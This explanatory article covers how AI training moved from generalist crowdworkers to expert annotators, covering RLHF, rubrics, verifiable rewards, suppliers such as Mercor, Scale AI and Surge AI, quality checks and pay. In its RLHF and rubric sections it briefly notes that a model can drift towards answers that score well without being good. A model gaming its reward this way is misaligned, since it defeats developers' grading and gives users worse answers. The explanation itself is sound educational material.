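# The shift from generalist crowdworkers to credentialed expert annotators in AI training data

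## What annotators do in AI training and how the work changed

Data annotators produce or judge the examples that developers use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some write answers for a model to imitate. Others choose the better of two machine-written replies or list what a good reply should contain. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns language from a very large amount of text. Most of the annotators' work comes afterwards, when the developer trains the model to be useful, accurate and safe.

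For years developers relied mainly on generalist annotators, who were chosen for literacy and care and had no specialist knowledge. Many were crowdworkers, hired through open online platforms, often for a few cents a task. From about 2023 demand moved towards expert annotators, chosen for their knowledge of the data's field, such as programmers, scientists, physicians, lawyers and bankers. Companies called expert networks emerged to recruit, test and pay them. Experts cost far more than crowdworkers, and people in the industry disagree about whether the extra spending produces better models. Much of the published evidence on the market comes from companies that sell expert data and so have a financial interest in the answer.

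### One medical question, four kinds of work

A hypothetical example shows what annotators produce. A user tells a chatbot that they take lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure, and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Many people do not know that adding ibuprofen to those two drugs can injure the kidneys, and the safe answer depends on this fact.

An annotator's most direct task is to write an example answer for the model to learn from. Given a question about taking ibuprofen, a physician might advise against it until a doctor or pharmacist has agreed, explain the risk, suggest paracetamol within its daily limit, and ask whether the user has kidney disease. The developer then adjusts the model to make it more likely to give that answer to that question, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step when it turned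 GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Writing answers from scratch is slow, and the model may imitate any mistakes in them.

In a preference comparison, the annotator reads two answers from the model and picks the better one, which is quicker than writing an answer. Suppose one answer to the ibuprofen question is warm and detailed, gives the usual dose and recommends taking the tablets with food. The other is curt but warns about the kidneys. A generalist could easily pick the warm one, because nothing in its text shows that the kidney warning is missing.

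Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into training. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that assigns each answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the estimated chance that an annotator prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the choices that annotators actually made. To gather choices faster, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from one prompt. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators supply no labels at this stage. A penalty keeps the assistant close to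 its fine-tuned starting point, because it can otherwise drift towards answers that score well without being good. If the annotators overlooked the kidney warning, the reward model does not learn to score answers higher for including it, and training does not make the assistant more likely to include it.

A preference comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. A rubric records the reason as a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a person or a model grades an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and holds that a grader should be able to check each criterion independently. For the ibuprofen question, a physician might award 10 points for the kidney warning, 6 for suggesting paracetamol with its daily limit and 4 for asking about existing kidney disease, then subtract 8 for any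 claim that food removes the danger. An answer that gives the warning and the alternative but doesn't ask about kidney disease earns 16 of the 20 available points, a score of 0.8. If it also claims that food removes the danger, the score falls to 0.4.

In training, a grading model usually applies the physician's rubric, and the total score serves as the reward. This is called AI feedback because a model makes the judgements in place of a person. The model can use one rubric to grade thousands of attempts at the same question, but the score does not account for anything the physician forgot to include. Under the four criteria above, an answer that also told the user to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets would lose no points.

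When a task has an automatic check, people exercise all their judgement at the start, in designing the task. The answer to the ibuprofen question can be worded in many ways, so a program cannot mark it directly, but a physician can write a related problem with one correct answer. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how quickly a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a man of 70 who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, it gives (140 − 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.4), or 50 millilitres a minute. The physician writes the case and the answer, and a program compares the model's number with 50 to produce a training signal called a verifiable reward. The model attempts the problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that end in the right number. In programming, the check is usually a set of tests that the model's code must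 pass.

Chen and colleagues recount that verifiable rewards worked well in mathematics and coding, but also exposed how many open-ended tasks have no answer that a program can confirm. The original question about the sore knee is one of these tasks. A model can calculate kidney function correctly and still give bad advice about ibuprofen. It can also reach 50 through errors that cancel out, which is why some rubrics grade the intermediate reasoning as well as the result.

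### The contractors behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the best-documented example of the generalist period. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, an annotation company. The contractors wrote the first prompts, because customers at the time seldom sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction. They also wrote model answers, ranked outputs for the reward model and evaluated the finished model. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT model was more than a hundred times smaller. Their work on tens of thousands of prompts had improved the model in ways that increasing its size had not.

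OpenAI selected annotators by testing their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot potentially harmful text, not their subject knowledge. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, the screening mainly compared candidates' judgements with those of OpenAI's own researchers, both in flagging sensitive content and in ranking answers. Successful candidates then received training and detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

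These annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. Two people guessing between two answers would agree half the time, so researchers usually correct agreement rates for chance. If each comparison is treated as an even choice between two answers, the corrected figure is about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues called the rate quite high for such a complex task, and in earlier OpenAI work on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

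They also recruited a separate group from the same suppliers, without a screening test, to find out whether other people would share the first group's preferences. The unscreened group liked InstructGPT about as much as the screened group did, and its members agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time. The paper does not explain the difference, but the test selected for sensitivity to harm, so perhaps there was no reason to expect it to raise agreement. Agreement should not be read as accuracy, though, because two annotators who both miss the kidney warning also agree.

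Another experiment measured how well one group's preferences predicted another's. The researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose data they had been trained on. The preferences of one set of contractors evidently predicted those of similar contractors fairly well. Whether they would also predict a nephrologist's is less clear, and Ouyang and colleagues described their model as aligned to a specific group of people, mostly their annotators and themselves.

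### Why demand moved towards specialists

Generalists suited InstructGPT partly because of what its users asked for. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts for the reward model, and brainstorming made up another 11.2%. One sample prompt in the paper asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. A careful reader can judge the result without any special qualification, and could also do the factual checks. Annotators marked whether an answer made things up. The headline comparison, in which 21% of InstructGPT's answers did so against 41% of GPT-3's, covered tasks where the answer was supposed to stay within a text the user had supplied, so annotators could check the answer against that text.

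As models improved, errors that anyone could see became rarer. The remaining errors were increasingly like the missing kidney warning, which only someone who knows the subject would notice in an otherwise fluent, polite and well-organised answer. A generalist comparing two such answers can judge them on little except style and length.

The other pressure came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Verifiable rewards suit this training well, but they require correct answer keys and problems hard enough that the model sometimes fails. In a preference comparison, other judgements may outweigh one annotator's mistake. A wrong answer key does more harm, because the program then penalises every correct attempt at that problem. Writing hard problems and confirming their answers therefore takes someone who could solve them.

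In June 2025, as OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale AI, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that over the previous six to twelve months the company had come to need more data expertise than Scale could provide. Fortune linked the change to OpenAI's turn towards reasoning models and agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI also had another reason to leave, because its competitor Meta had just bought a large stake in Scale, although Forbes had reported that the winding-down began months before the deal.

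Suppliers make a stronger claim. Appen (2026), an Australian annotation company, told investors in May 2026 that every new capability a model needs, from reasoning to an understanding of the physical world, requires fresh human data, and that "this is not a temporary gap". That may be true, but Appen has a financial interest in the claim because it sells such data.

### Cuts and hiring at xAI and Scale AI

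The clearest public sign of the change came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which employed its annotators directly and called them AI tutors. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2025, it dismissed at least 500 of its team of about 1,500. The night before, it had asked the team to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine by Friday morning. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, quotes the email that followed: "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day, xAI promised on X to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold "immediately". It did not say in the post how many specialists it already had, so outsiders could not check the promise.

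Specialists in the new posts would label and annotate material and supply their own data, including audio recordings and video sessions, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. By March 2026, xAI was advertising for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach its chatbot, Grok, about subjects as narrow as leveraged loan syndication, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026).

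Scale AI made a similar but much smaller cut in autumn 2025, when it closed a team of contractors in Dallas who worked on generalist tasks such as improving chatbots' writing. The team had just over a dozen members, according to TelecomLive's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*. Scale said that the industry had turned to expert work and that better chatbots had reduced the need for generalist tasks. Burnaby House's *Scale AI Cuts Generalist AI Team in Dallas* (2026), a second-hand account of the same Business Insider report, adds that Scale called the team a small experimental programme and invited its members to keep working through Outlier, its gig-work platform. It also reports that Scale had already laid off 200 employees and 500 contractors, citing overhiring, and that Google and OpenAI, two of its largest customers, had halted their work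 with it after the Meta deal. Losing that business might have led Scale to close the team even without a shift to expert work.

Hiring of specialists has also been interrupted. In June 2026 xAI paused it, after recruiting accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians since the start of the year. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) called the pause a potential shift in how the company develops its technology. The reason appears to have been practical. *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) describes the pause as temporary and reports that the company was struggling to process its applicants. A week later xAI gave the annotation team a new head, and the team still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The pause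 came nine months after xAI publicly committed itself to specialists, but it is weak evidence that the company had lost interest in their work.

### What became of the older crowdwork firms

Three of the best-known companies built on large general workforces, Appen, Sama and Amazon Mechanical Turk, have all had serious trouble, but for different reasons, and one of them is growing again. This suggests that experts did not simply displace generalists, because then the companies should have shrunk together and for the same reason.

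Appen was founded in 1996 and counts more than a million contractors. In March 2024 it lost its contract with Google, which Motley Fool Australia's *Appen shares sink after 10% drop in revenue for 1H FY25* (2025) names as a major cause of its falling revenue the following year. In 2025, Appen's revenue in China rose 75% while its revenue elsewhere fell 21%, according to its *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026). Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) report that in the first half of 2026 revenue in China rose 80% to $76.2 million, while revenue from the rest of the business fell 27% to $43.7 million. Appen blamed the fall on lower volumes of "traditional work", which growth in new areas had not yet made up for. Those areas include coding, science, finance and robotics, though the company was also winning projects in its old specialities of speech and search relevance. By the third quarter, group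 revenue was 34% higher than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Appen (APX) investor relations material*. The figures outside China fit a move towards specialist work. The growth in China came from generative AI projects in general, and Appen does not say how much of that work called for experts.

Sama, which ran large annotation centres in East Africa, is closing down. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* reports that the company issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi in April 2026, after Meta ended a contract for content and data annotation. In November, Sama told creditors that it was liquidating its assets. It attributed this to litigation, according to Perrigo (2026) in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. The closure illustrates the danger of depending on a few large clients, but it is little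 evidence of a shift to expert annotators.

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, the original crowdwork marketplace, in 2005 to connect buyers with people who would label images, transcribe audio or answer surveys for a few cents a task. The service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to a notice on its site, and in late August Amazon announced that it would shut permanently on 30 September. Amazon gave no reason beyond an internal "assessment". Krista Pawloski, a long-standing Mechanical Turk worker and an organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, described years of decline in which Amazon invested little and workers left for competitors. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Swiss researchers, who found that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI models to do their tasks. This is a serious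 problem for buyers of training data, because a developer that pays for human judgement may be getting another model's output.

### Expertise, credentials and pay

Accounts of the shift often conflate expertise, credentials and pay. The three tend to go together, but exceptions are common enough to matter. Expertise is knowledge that lets an annotator see what is wrong with an answer. A credential is a degree, licence or job history that a recruiter takes as a sign of expertise. Pay is what the annotator's time costs, which depends on what else the annotator could do with it.

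The InstructGPT contractors were generalists, yet *Decoding Alignment* records that 90% of them had an undergraduate or master's education. Most were under 35, and just over half were in South-East Asia. The shift to experts therefore meant that developers began to consider whether annotators' education matched the question, rather than whether they were educated at all.

A credential can also be a poor guide to whether someone has the expertise a task needs. A dermatologist and a kidney specialist both hold medical licences, but a hospital pharmacist with no medical degree might do better than the dermatologist on the ibuprofen question. The comedians on xAI's recruiting list have an expertise that no licence certifies.

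Recruiters can avoid some of this by testing the skill itself. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF, describes a common procedure that compares candidates' judgements with each other's and with experts', then keeps only the candidates who agree closely with the experts. A crowdworker with no degree could pass, though the developer would still need some experts to supply the reference judgements.

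How much a qualification test reveals about annotators depends on its difficulty. *HREF* (2024), a project on evaluating how well models follow instructions, required a bachelor's degree, an approval rating above 99% on the recruiting platform Prolific, and at least nine correct answers out of ten on a qualification test. It gave the test to 50 people and took on 16 of them. The test used pairs of answers that were easy to tell apart, so passing it showed that annotators were paying attention, not that they were experts. They earned $16 an hour, well below the $45 to $100 an hour that xAI advertised for its tutors in September 2025.

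Pay is the weakest indicator of quality of the three. Surgeons' time is expensive because hospitals also want it, and the rate would be the same if they rushed through the comparisons. If well-paid physicians do better than low-paid crowdworkers, a developer cannot tell from that result alone what it should be paying for, because the two groups differ in knowledge, qualifications and how much they have to lose by careless work.

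## How companies recruit, test and manage expert annotators

Most AI developers buy the work of pharmacists, bankers and other experts from expert networks instead of recruiting the experts themselves. The developer seldom meets the annotators, and the annotators often do not know whose model they are training. Because the developer cannot see how carefully the annotators work, much of what an expert network does is meant to show that they were careful.

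### From specification to delivery

Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot gives fluent but unsafe advice about combining medicines, like the answer on ibuprofen that left out the kidney warning. The developer sends an expert network a specification for, say, 2,000 questions of the kind patients ask, each with a reference answer and a rubric, all written by practising physicians or pharmacists. It might also require that its current model fail each question at least some of the time, since the model learns little from questions it already answers well.

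The network then contacts professionals already registered with it and advertises for the rest, sometimes through other recruiters. Josh Dzieza described applicants' experience in a March 2026 feature for The Verge, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One worker, given the pseudonym Katya, had lost her content-marketing job to AI. A LinkedIn advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles led her to a page belonging to Mercor, one of the largest expert networks, where she was told to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she did the interview, and Melvin asked specific questions about her CV.

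Mercor's founders built their interviewing software in 2023, when they could no longer keep up with applicants by hand. The software ran structured 20-minute video assessments, according to Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm. An interview like this can show that someone talks sensibly about their field, but it is less useful for judging whether they can write a good rubric. A network may therefore add a short paid trial, in which candidates do a few real tasks and a reviewer grades the results.

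Mercor offered a worker named Katya a job on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed rubric. One task took several hours, and workers at a later stage reviewed it. Managers referred to the chatbot's developer only as "the client".

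Companies generally review work in layers because different people can see different faults. On the medicines project, a first reviewer with no medical training could check that each criterion was clear and that the weights added up, but it would take a pharmacist to notice that the rubric did not penalise an answer for telling patients to stop their blood-pressure tablets. The developer may then inspect a sample before accepting the batch. Once the developer has trained its model on the data, the model should fail fewer of those questions, and the developer will probably request something else in its next specification, so demand for any one kind of expert can end abruptly.

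### How Mercor moved from programmers to experts

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in 2023, when all three were 19, to match programmers in India with American companies. AI developers then began asking whether it could find professionals to produce training data, and enough asked that the founders changed the business. Contrary Research dates the change to 2024 and 2025. Mercor kept its interviewing software, which let a small staff handle many people. The company had 30 full-time employees when its annualised revenue reached $50 million.

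Most published revenue figures for Mercor are annualised, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. By that measure, its revenue grew from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million by September, according to TechCrunch figures relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). Foody said that it passed $2 billion in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

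*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published by The Information, cites financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. That implies about $360 million for 2025. At least one summary misreported the 70% as growth over the first half of 2025, which makes the rise look much smaller than it was. The $614 million is compatible with the annualised $2 billion only because revenue grew so steeply. An annualised $2 billion means about $167 million in June alone, more than a quarter of the half-year's total. Both figures include what Mercor passes on to its annotators, roughly two-thirds of revenue.

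About 91% of Mercor's revenue for the half-year came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are top customers. If one of them took the work in-house or switched supplier, Mercor's loss could be severe. Mercor, which was raising money at the time, forecast that such companies would supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report.

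Mercor raised $750 million on 10 November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that the money is meant to help Mercor sell other businesses the testing and training it developed for AI developers. The $750 million includes a tender offer, in which employees sell some of their shares, and Riley notes that Mercor has not disclosed how much of the total is new capital.

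The chipmaker Nvidia, one of the investors, is also a customer. It paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter for data from experts in law, finance and science, according to press reports relayed by 金融界's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026). Some of the revenue that supports Mercor's valuation therefore comes from one of its shareholders.

Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". In The Verge's feature, Mercor put the number of people working in a given week at about 30,000, or 0.6% of five million. Foody's figure presumably includes everyone who has signed up or ever worked there.

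### Hours, finished data and training environments

Suppliers sell expert labour in several forms, and the form largely determines who pays for bad work. A developer that buys hours directs the experts itself and pays for their time even if the results are poor, whereas one that buys finished data can send back a batch that fails inspection. Suppliers also sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent practises, such as a copy of an accounting program with tasks and automatic checks. Experts help to build the environment, but the agent can then use it thousands of times without them.

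Mercor's original business was the closest to selling experts' hours. According to SiliconANGLE, its website in 2025 described a flat percentage fee on top of experts' earnings. It has since added custom tests for businesses, and in July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on. Dina (2026) points out in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the purchase was a possible conflict of interest, because Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before his company bought it.

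Surge AI mainly sells finished data, though it now offers training environments too. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 and ran it without outside investment until at least mid-2025. Its annotators work through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, and use Surge's own software, so Surge controls the hiring, the instructions and the checks. Reuters reported in 2025 that it had contracted with more than a million people. It had only about 110 employees, and its 2024 revenue was about $1.2 billion, more than three times Mercor's revenue a year later.

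Scale AI also delivers finished data, which it produces with large managed workforces and through Outlier. Its recent history shows that customers care about a supplier's independence. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Several of Meta's competitors then reportedly stopped sending Scale their specifications, which show what a developer is trying to teach its next model. SiliconANGLE suggests that some of Mercor's growth that year came from these customers. Nvidia, however, was still buying from Scale in August 2026.

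The other well-known suppliers differ mainly in what they did before they sold training data. Handshake ran a careers network for university students, which gives it a direct route to graduates and doctoral researchers. The start-up micro1, like Mercor, began as a recruiter that used AI interviews, and its main asset is a pool of people it has already screened. Snorkel AI started with software for labelling data with rules written in code, a method its founders, researchers from Stanford, had developed. It now sells finished datasets produced with both such tools and experts' work.

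A developer can also employ annotators itself, as xAI did with its tutors. Researchers can then correct misunderstandings the same day, and the specification stays inside the company. But the developer has to find specialists it may need for only six weeks, such as an expert in syndicated loans, and xAI's trouble processing applicants suggests that this is a lot of work. Nvidia has its own data team and also buys from Mercor, Scale and another supplier, Turing, though it still relies heavily on AI-generated data.

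### Known answers, repeated items and senior review

The oldest check in annotation is to mix in items whose answers the supplier already knows. Someone who guesses on 20 such items with two choices each will get about 10 right and has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more. The method is cheap and catches careless people quickly. But it requires items with an undisputed answer, and those items tend to be easy. It also works poorly for rubrics, because two good physicians will write different ones for the same question.

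Companies can also give the same item to several people and compare their judgements. Disagreement can reveal a careless annotator, unclear instructions or a question on which competent people differ, but the agreement rate alone does not show which. A supplier that removes whoever disagrees most may lose the one person who noticed a real error, such as an omitted kidney warning.

For expert work, the industry relies most on review by someone senior. A good reviewer can explain what is wrong and how to fix it. But reviewers' time is expensive, and they may be careless too.

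### Paying for effort that the buyer cannot see

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the underlying problem mathematically for preference comparisons in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, an annotator pays attention to a fraction of the items and answers the rest at random. Attention is tiring, and the company cannot see how large that fraction is. If it pays a fixed sum per item or per hour, the annotator earns the same at any level of effort and has no financial incentive to make any. Economists call this moral hazard. The remedy is to tie some of the pay to a measurement that rises with effort, but it is hard to find one that rises clearly enough.

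The obvious candidate is agreement with an expert. For a given pair of answers, let p be the chance that an attentive annotator prefers the first answer, and pₑ the chance that the expert does. The expected rate of agreement is then

(1 + cη) / 2,

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) over all the items. When both people have a strong and shared preference, c is close to 1 and agreement depends heavily on effort. When the choice is close, c is near 0, and a conscientious annotator agrees with the expert hardly more often than a coin would.

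The second check that Liu and colleagues examine is to show annotators some items twice and see whether they make the same choice. If δ (delta) is the chance that an attentive annotator's second answer is effectively a fresh guess, the expected rate of agreement is

(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2.

This does not depend on p, so annotators with unusual tastes pass as easily as those with ordinary tastes, provided their tastes are stable.

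Suppose, for example, that a company wants to tell an annotator who attends to every item from one who attends to 80% of them, and accepts a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Agreement at full attention | Agreement at 80% attention | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear choices (p and pₑ both 0.9) | 82% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| Expert, close choices (p and pₑ both 0.6) | 52% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |
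| Same annotator asked twice (δ = 0.1) | 95% | 86% | about 110 |

Real datasets contain both clear and close choices. Liu and colleagues estimated preference probabilities for four public datasets and calculated the fewest items that any expert check would need, even if the true probabilities were known. Three of the four needed between 100 and 500 items to reduce the error to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its choices were clear. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, an expert might therefore have to re-examine several hundred of them for a weekly assessment. Liu and colleagues observe that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

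Asking an annotator the same question twice costs much less than an expert's check, but it measures only whether the answers are consistent. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be consistent without making any effort, and a generalist who misses the kidney warning both times will be consistent too. The model doesn't cover either case, because it treats inattentive choices as random. An expert's check can also catch choices that are consistent but wrong. It would probably be sensible for a supplier to screen everyone with repeated items and save its experts for the items where knowledge matters.

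The company then has to tie pay to this measurement. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the measured agreement rate. Under a binary contract, the annotator gets a bonus only for passing a threshold. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal case in which the company can see effort directly. With n checked items, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the linear contract, but only to 1/√(n log n) under the binary one. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the linear contract's shortfall to a quarter and the binary contract's to a little under half. They also prove that no contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

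Accurate measurement and a well-designed bonus make each other more effective. If annotators care only about expected pay and the cost of effort, the reward for a little more attention is the bonus rate multiplied by c/2 for an expert check, or by (1 − δ)/2 for repeats. For the close choices in the table, a company using expert checks would need a bonus rate more than 22 times as high as one using repeats to motivate annotators equally.

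These methods suit preference comparisons, which annotators produce by the hundred, but are much harder to apply to the work that expert networks increasingly sell. A physician who spends four hours on each question and rubric finishes about ten a week. That is too few for a statistical test to measure effort well, so someone competent has to read the work.

### Cancelled projects and falling pay

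The working conditions journalists describe are often poor, and some directly affect the quality of the data. Katya liked her first Mercor project, which felt like a real job, but the work stopped after two days, and some days later a supervisor announced on Slack that the project was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor offered her another project early on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed. She was afraid of losing this project too, so she worked until she had to sleep. Liu and colleagues list exhaustion among the ordinary causes of bad labels.

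The new project was also a strange use of an expert network, because it was close to the generalist work that expert annotation was supposed to replace. Mercor had recruited Katya as a writer, but she was now rating conversations in which people, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, practised their English with a chatbot.

Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, had a similar experience. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired her for a total of seven projects and dropped her from all of them, she wrote in a Wired essay excerpted by Longreads. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies told her roughly the same. This defence is partly true, because the developer decides when it has enough data. But the supplier decides whether to pay annotators between projects, and a project that loses its annotators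 also loses what they had learned about the instructions.

Pay has also fallen on some projects. Mercor ended one called Musen, which employed roughly 5,000 people, and offered workers a place on a new project at a lower hourly rate. Mercor said the new project had a steadier supply of tasks and let people work more hours a week. Contractors who spoke to The Verge and Wired also complained of declining pay and poor management.

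People accept these terms partly because they have few alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find jobs, and employees who do the work in the evenings. Unemployed lawyers may be as good as practicing ones, but a supplier that depends on a weak job market could struggle to keep its best people when the market improves. Nobody has published a measurement of how turnover affects the data.

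### Chatbots, false credentials and employment status

Some workers on expert networks, like some on Mechanical Turk, pass their tasks to chatbots. Mercor has caught contractors using AI to criticise AI, its spokeswoman acknowledged in an article reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). The company requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this. Such software can detect activity at the keyboard but not how hard someone is thinking, and a second device is easy to hide. Repeating items to check for consistency may not help either, because a chatbot will often give the same answer twice.

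The same tools can help an applicant get through an interview. Mercor says it requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens. A background check can confirm an applicant's name, degree and employer, but it does not prove that the same person later does the work. Suppliers have little reason to publish how many false credentials they find, so buyers cannot easily compare suppliers. Grading real tasks is better protection, because whether an annotator consistently writes good rubrics matters more to the developer than whether their credentials are real.

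Closer supervision carries a legal risk. Most annotators are independent contractors, who generally have no right to overtime or a minimum wage. In May 2025 a proposed class action in California alleged that Surge AI had misclassified annotators as contractors. As of November 2026 there was no public ruling or settlement. California law presumes that workers are employees unless, among other conditions, they are free from the company's control over how they do the job. Tracking software, compulsory training and detailed instructions help a supplier guarantee quality, but they could also count as evidence of control.

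### The Mercor breach and customers' secrets

In late March 2026, attackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, widely used open-source software that connects programs to AI models. Mercor confirmed the attack. The hackers claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, and the breach may have exposed contractors' personal information. Several class actions followed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, Wired reported, and had not resumed it by late July.

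Annotators risked identity theft, because expert networks routinely collect identity documents and interview recordings. Developers could lose trade secrets, since a large set of rubrics comes close to a plan for a company's next model. Mercor holds such material for several direct competitors, so a single breach can expose them all.

Mercor's choice of customers has raised the same worry. In late November 2026 The Information reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia the following year and seek more customers there, including Chinese AI developers (Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). The founders of micro1 and Scale AI publicly attacked its sales to Chinese customers (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.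 The critics have a commercial interest, as micro1 competes with Mercor for the same contracts. But an American developer would find it hard to verify the denial, because experts who have spent months learning what one customer wants can use that knowledge on their next project without copying any files.

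## What expert annotation costs per hour and per usable label

Experts earn several times as much per hour as generalists. The developer also pays for the supplier's markup, reviewers' time, and work that fails review. An expert's item tends to take hours, while a generalist's comparison takes minutes. With plausible figures, the extra time raises the cost per label more than the higher hourly rate does.

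### Advertised rates since 2023

Crowdwork buyers paid by the task, so hourly figures for crowdwork are rough. A worker who earned five cents a task and finished one every minute made $3 an hour. aitrainer.work, a job-board blog and not a strong source, puts high-volume labelling at $2 to $5 an hour in 2023. Projects that screened their annotators paid more. HREF, which required a bachelor's degree, paid $16 an hour in 2024.

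Rates for professionals are easier to find, but most date from 2025 or later. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* (gadallon) lists several from Mercor's job board in about late 2025. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiter's guide updated in April 2026, gives Mercor's rates for physicians and lawyers. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) repeats rates that Bloomberg reported in October 2026. The most recent figures are in *The AI Training Rate Card* (AITraining.jobs), which gives the median rate on each platform's job board over the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

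Later rates for generalists come from two Mercor projects. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* covers Nova, a project from November 2025. Mercor's advertisement for the other, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, was still open in October 2026.

| Annotators | Date | Rate offered per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists, high-volume labelling | 2023 | $2–5 | aitrainer.work |
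| Generalists, Nova project | November 2025 | $16 | Business Insider |
| Generalists, research questions | October 2026 | $50–60 | Mercor |
| Programmers expert in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code | Late 2025 | $90–150 | gadallon |
| Software engineers | October 2026 | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Software and IT | December 2026 | $30–110, depending on platform | AITraining.jobs |
| Biologists with doctorates | Late 2025 | $60–80 | gadallon |
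| Condensed-matter physicists | October 2026 | Up to $170 | PYMNTS |
| Mathematics and science, US residents | December 2026 | $90 | AITraining.jobs |
| Physicians at Mercor | 2025–26 | $130–170 | Lu |
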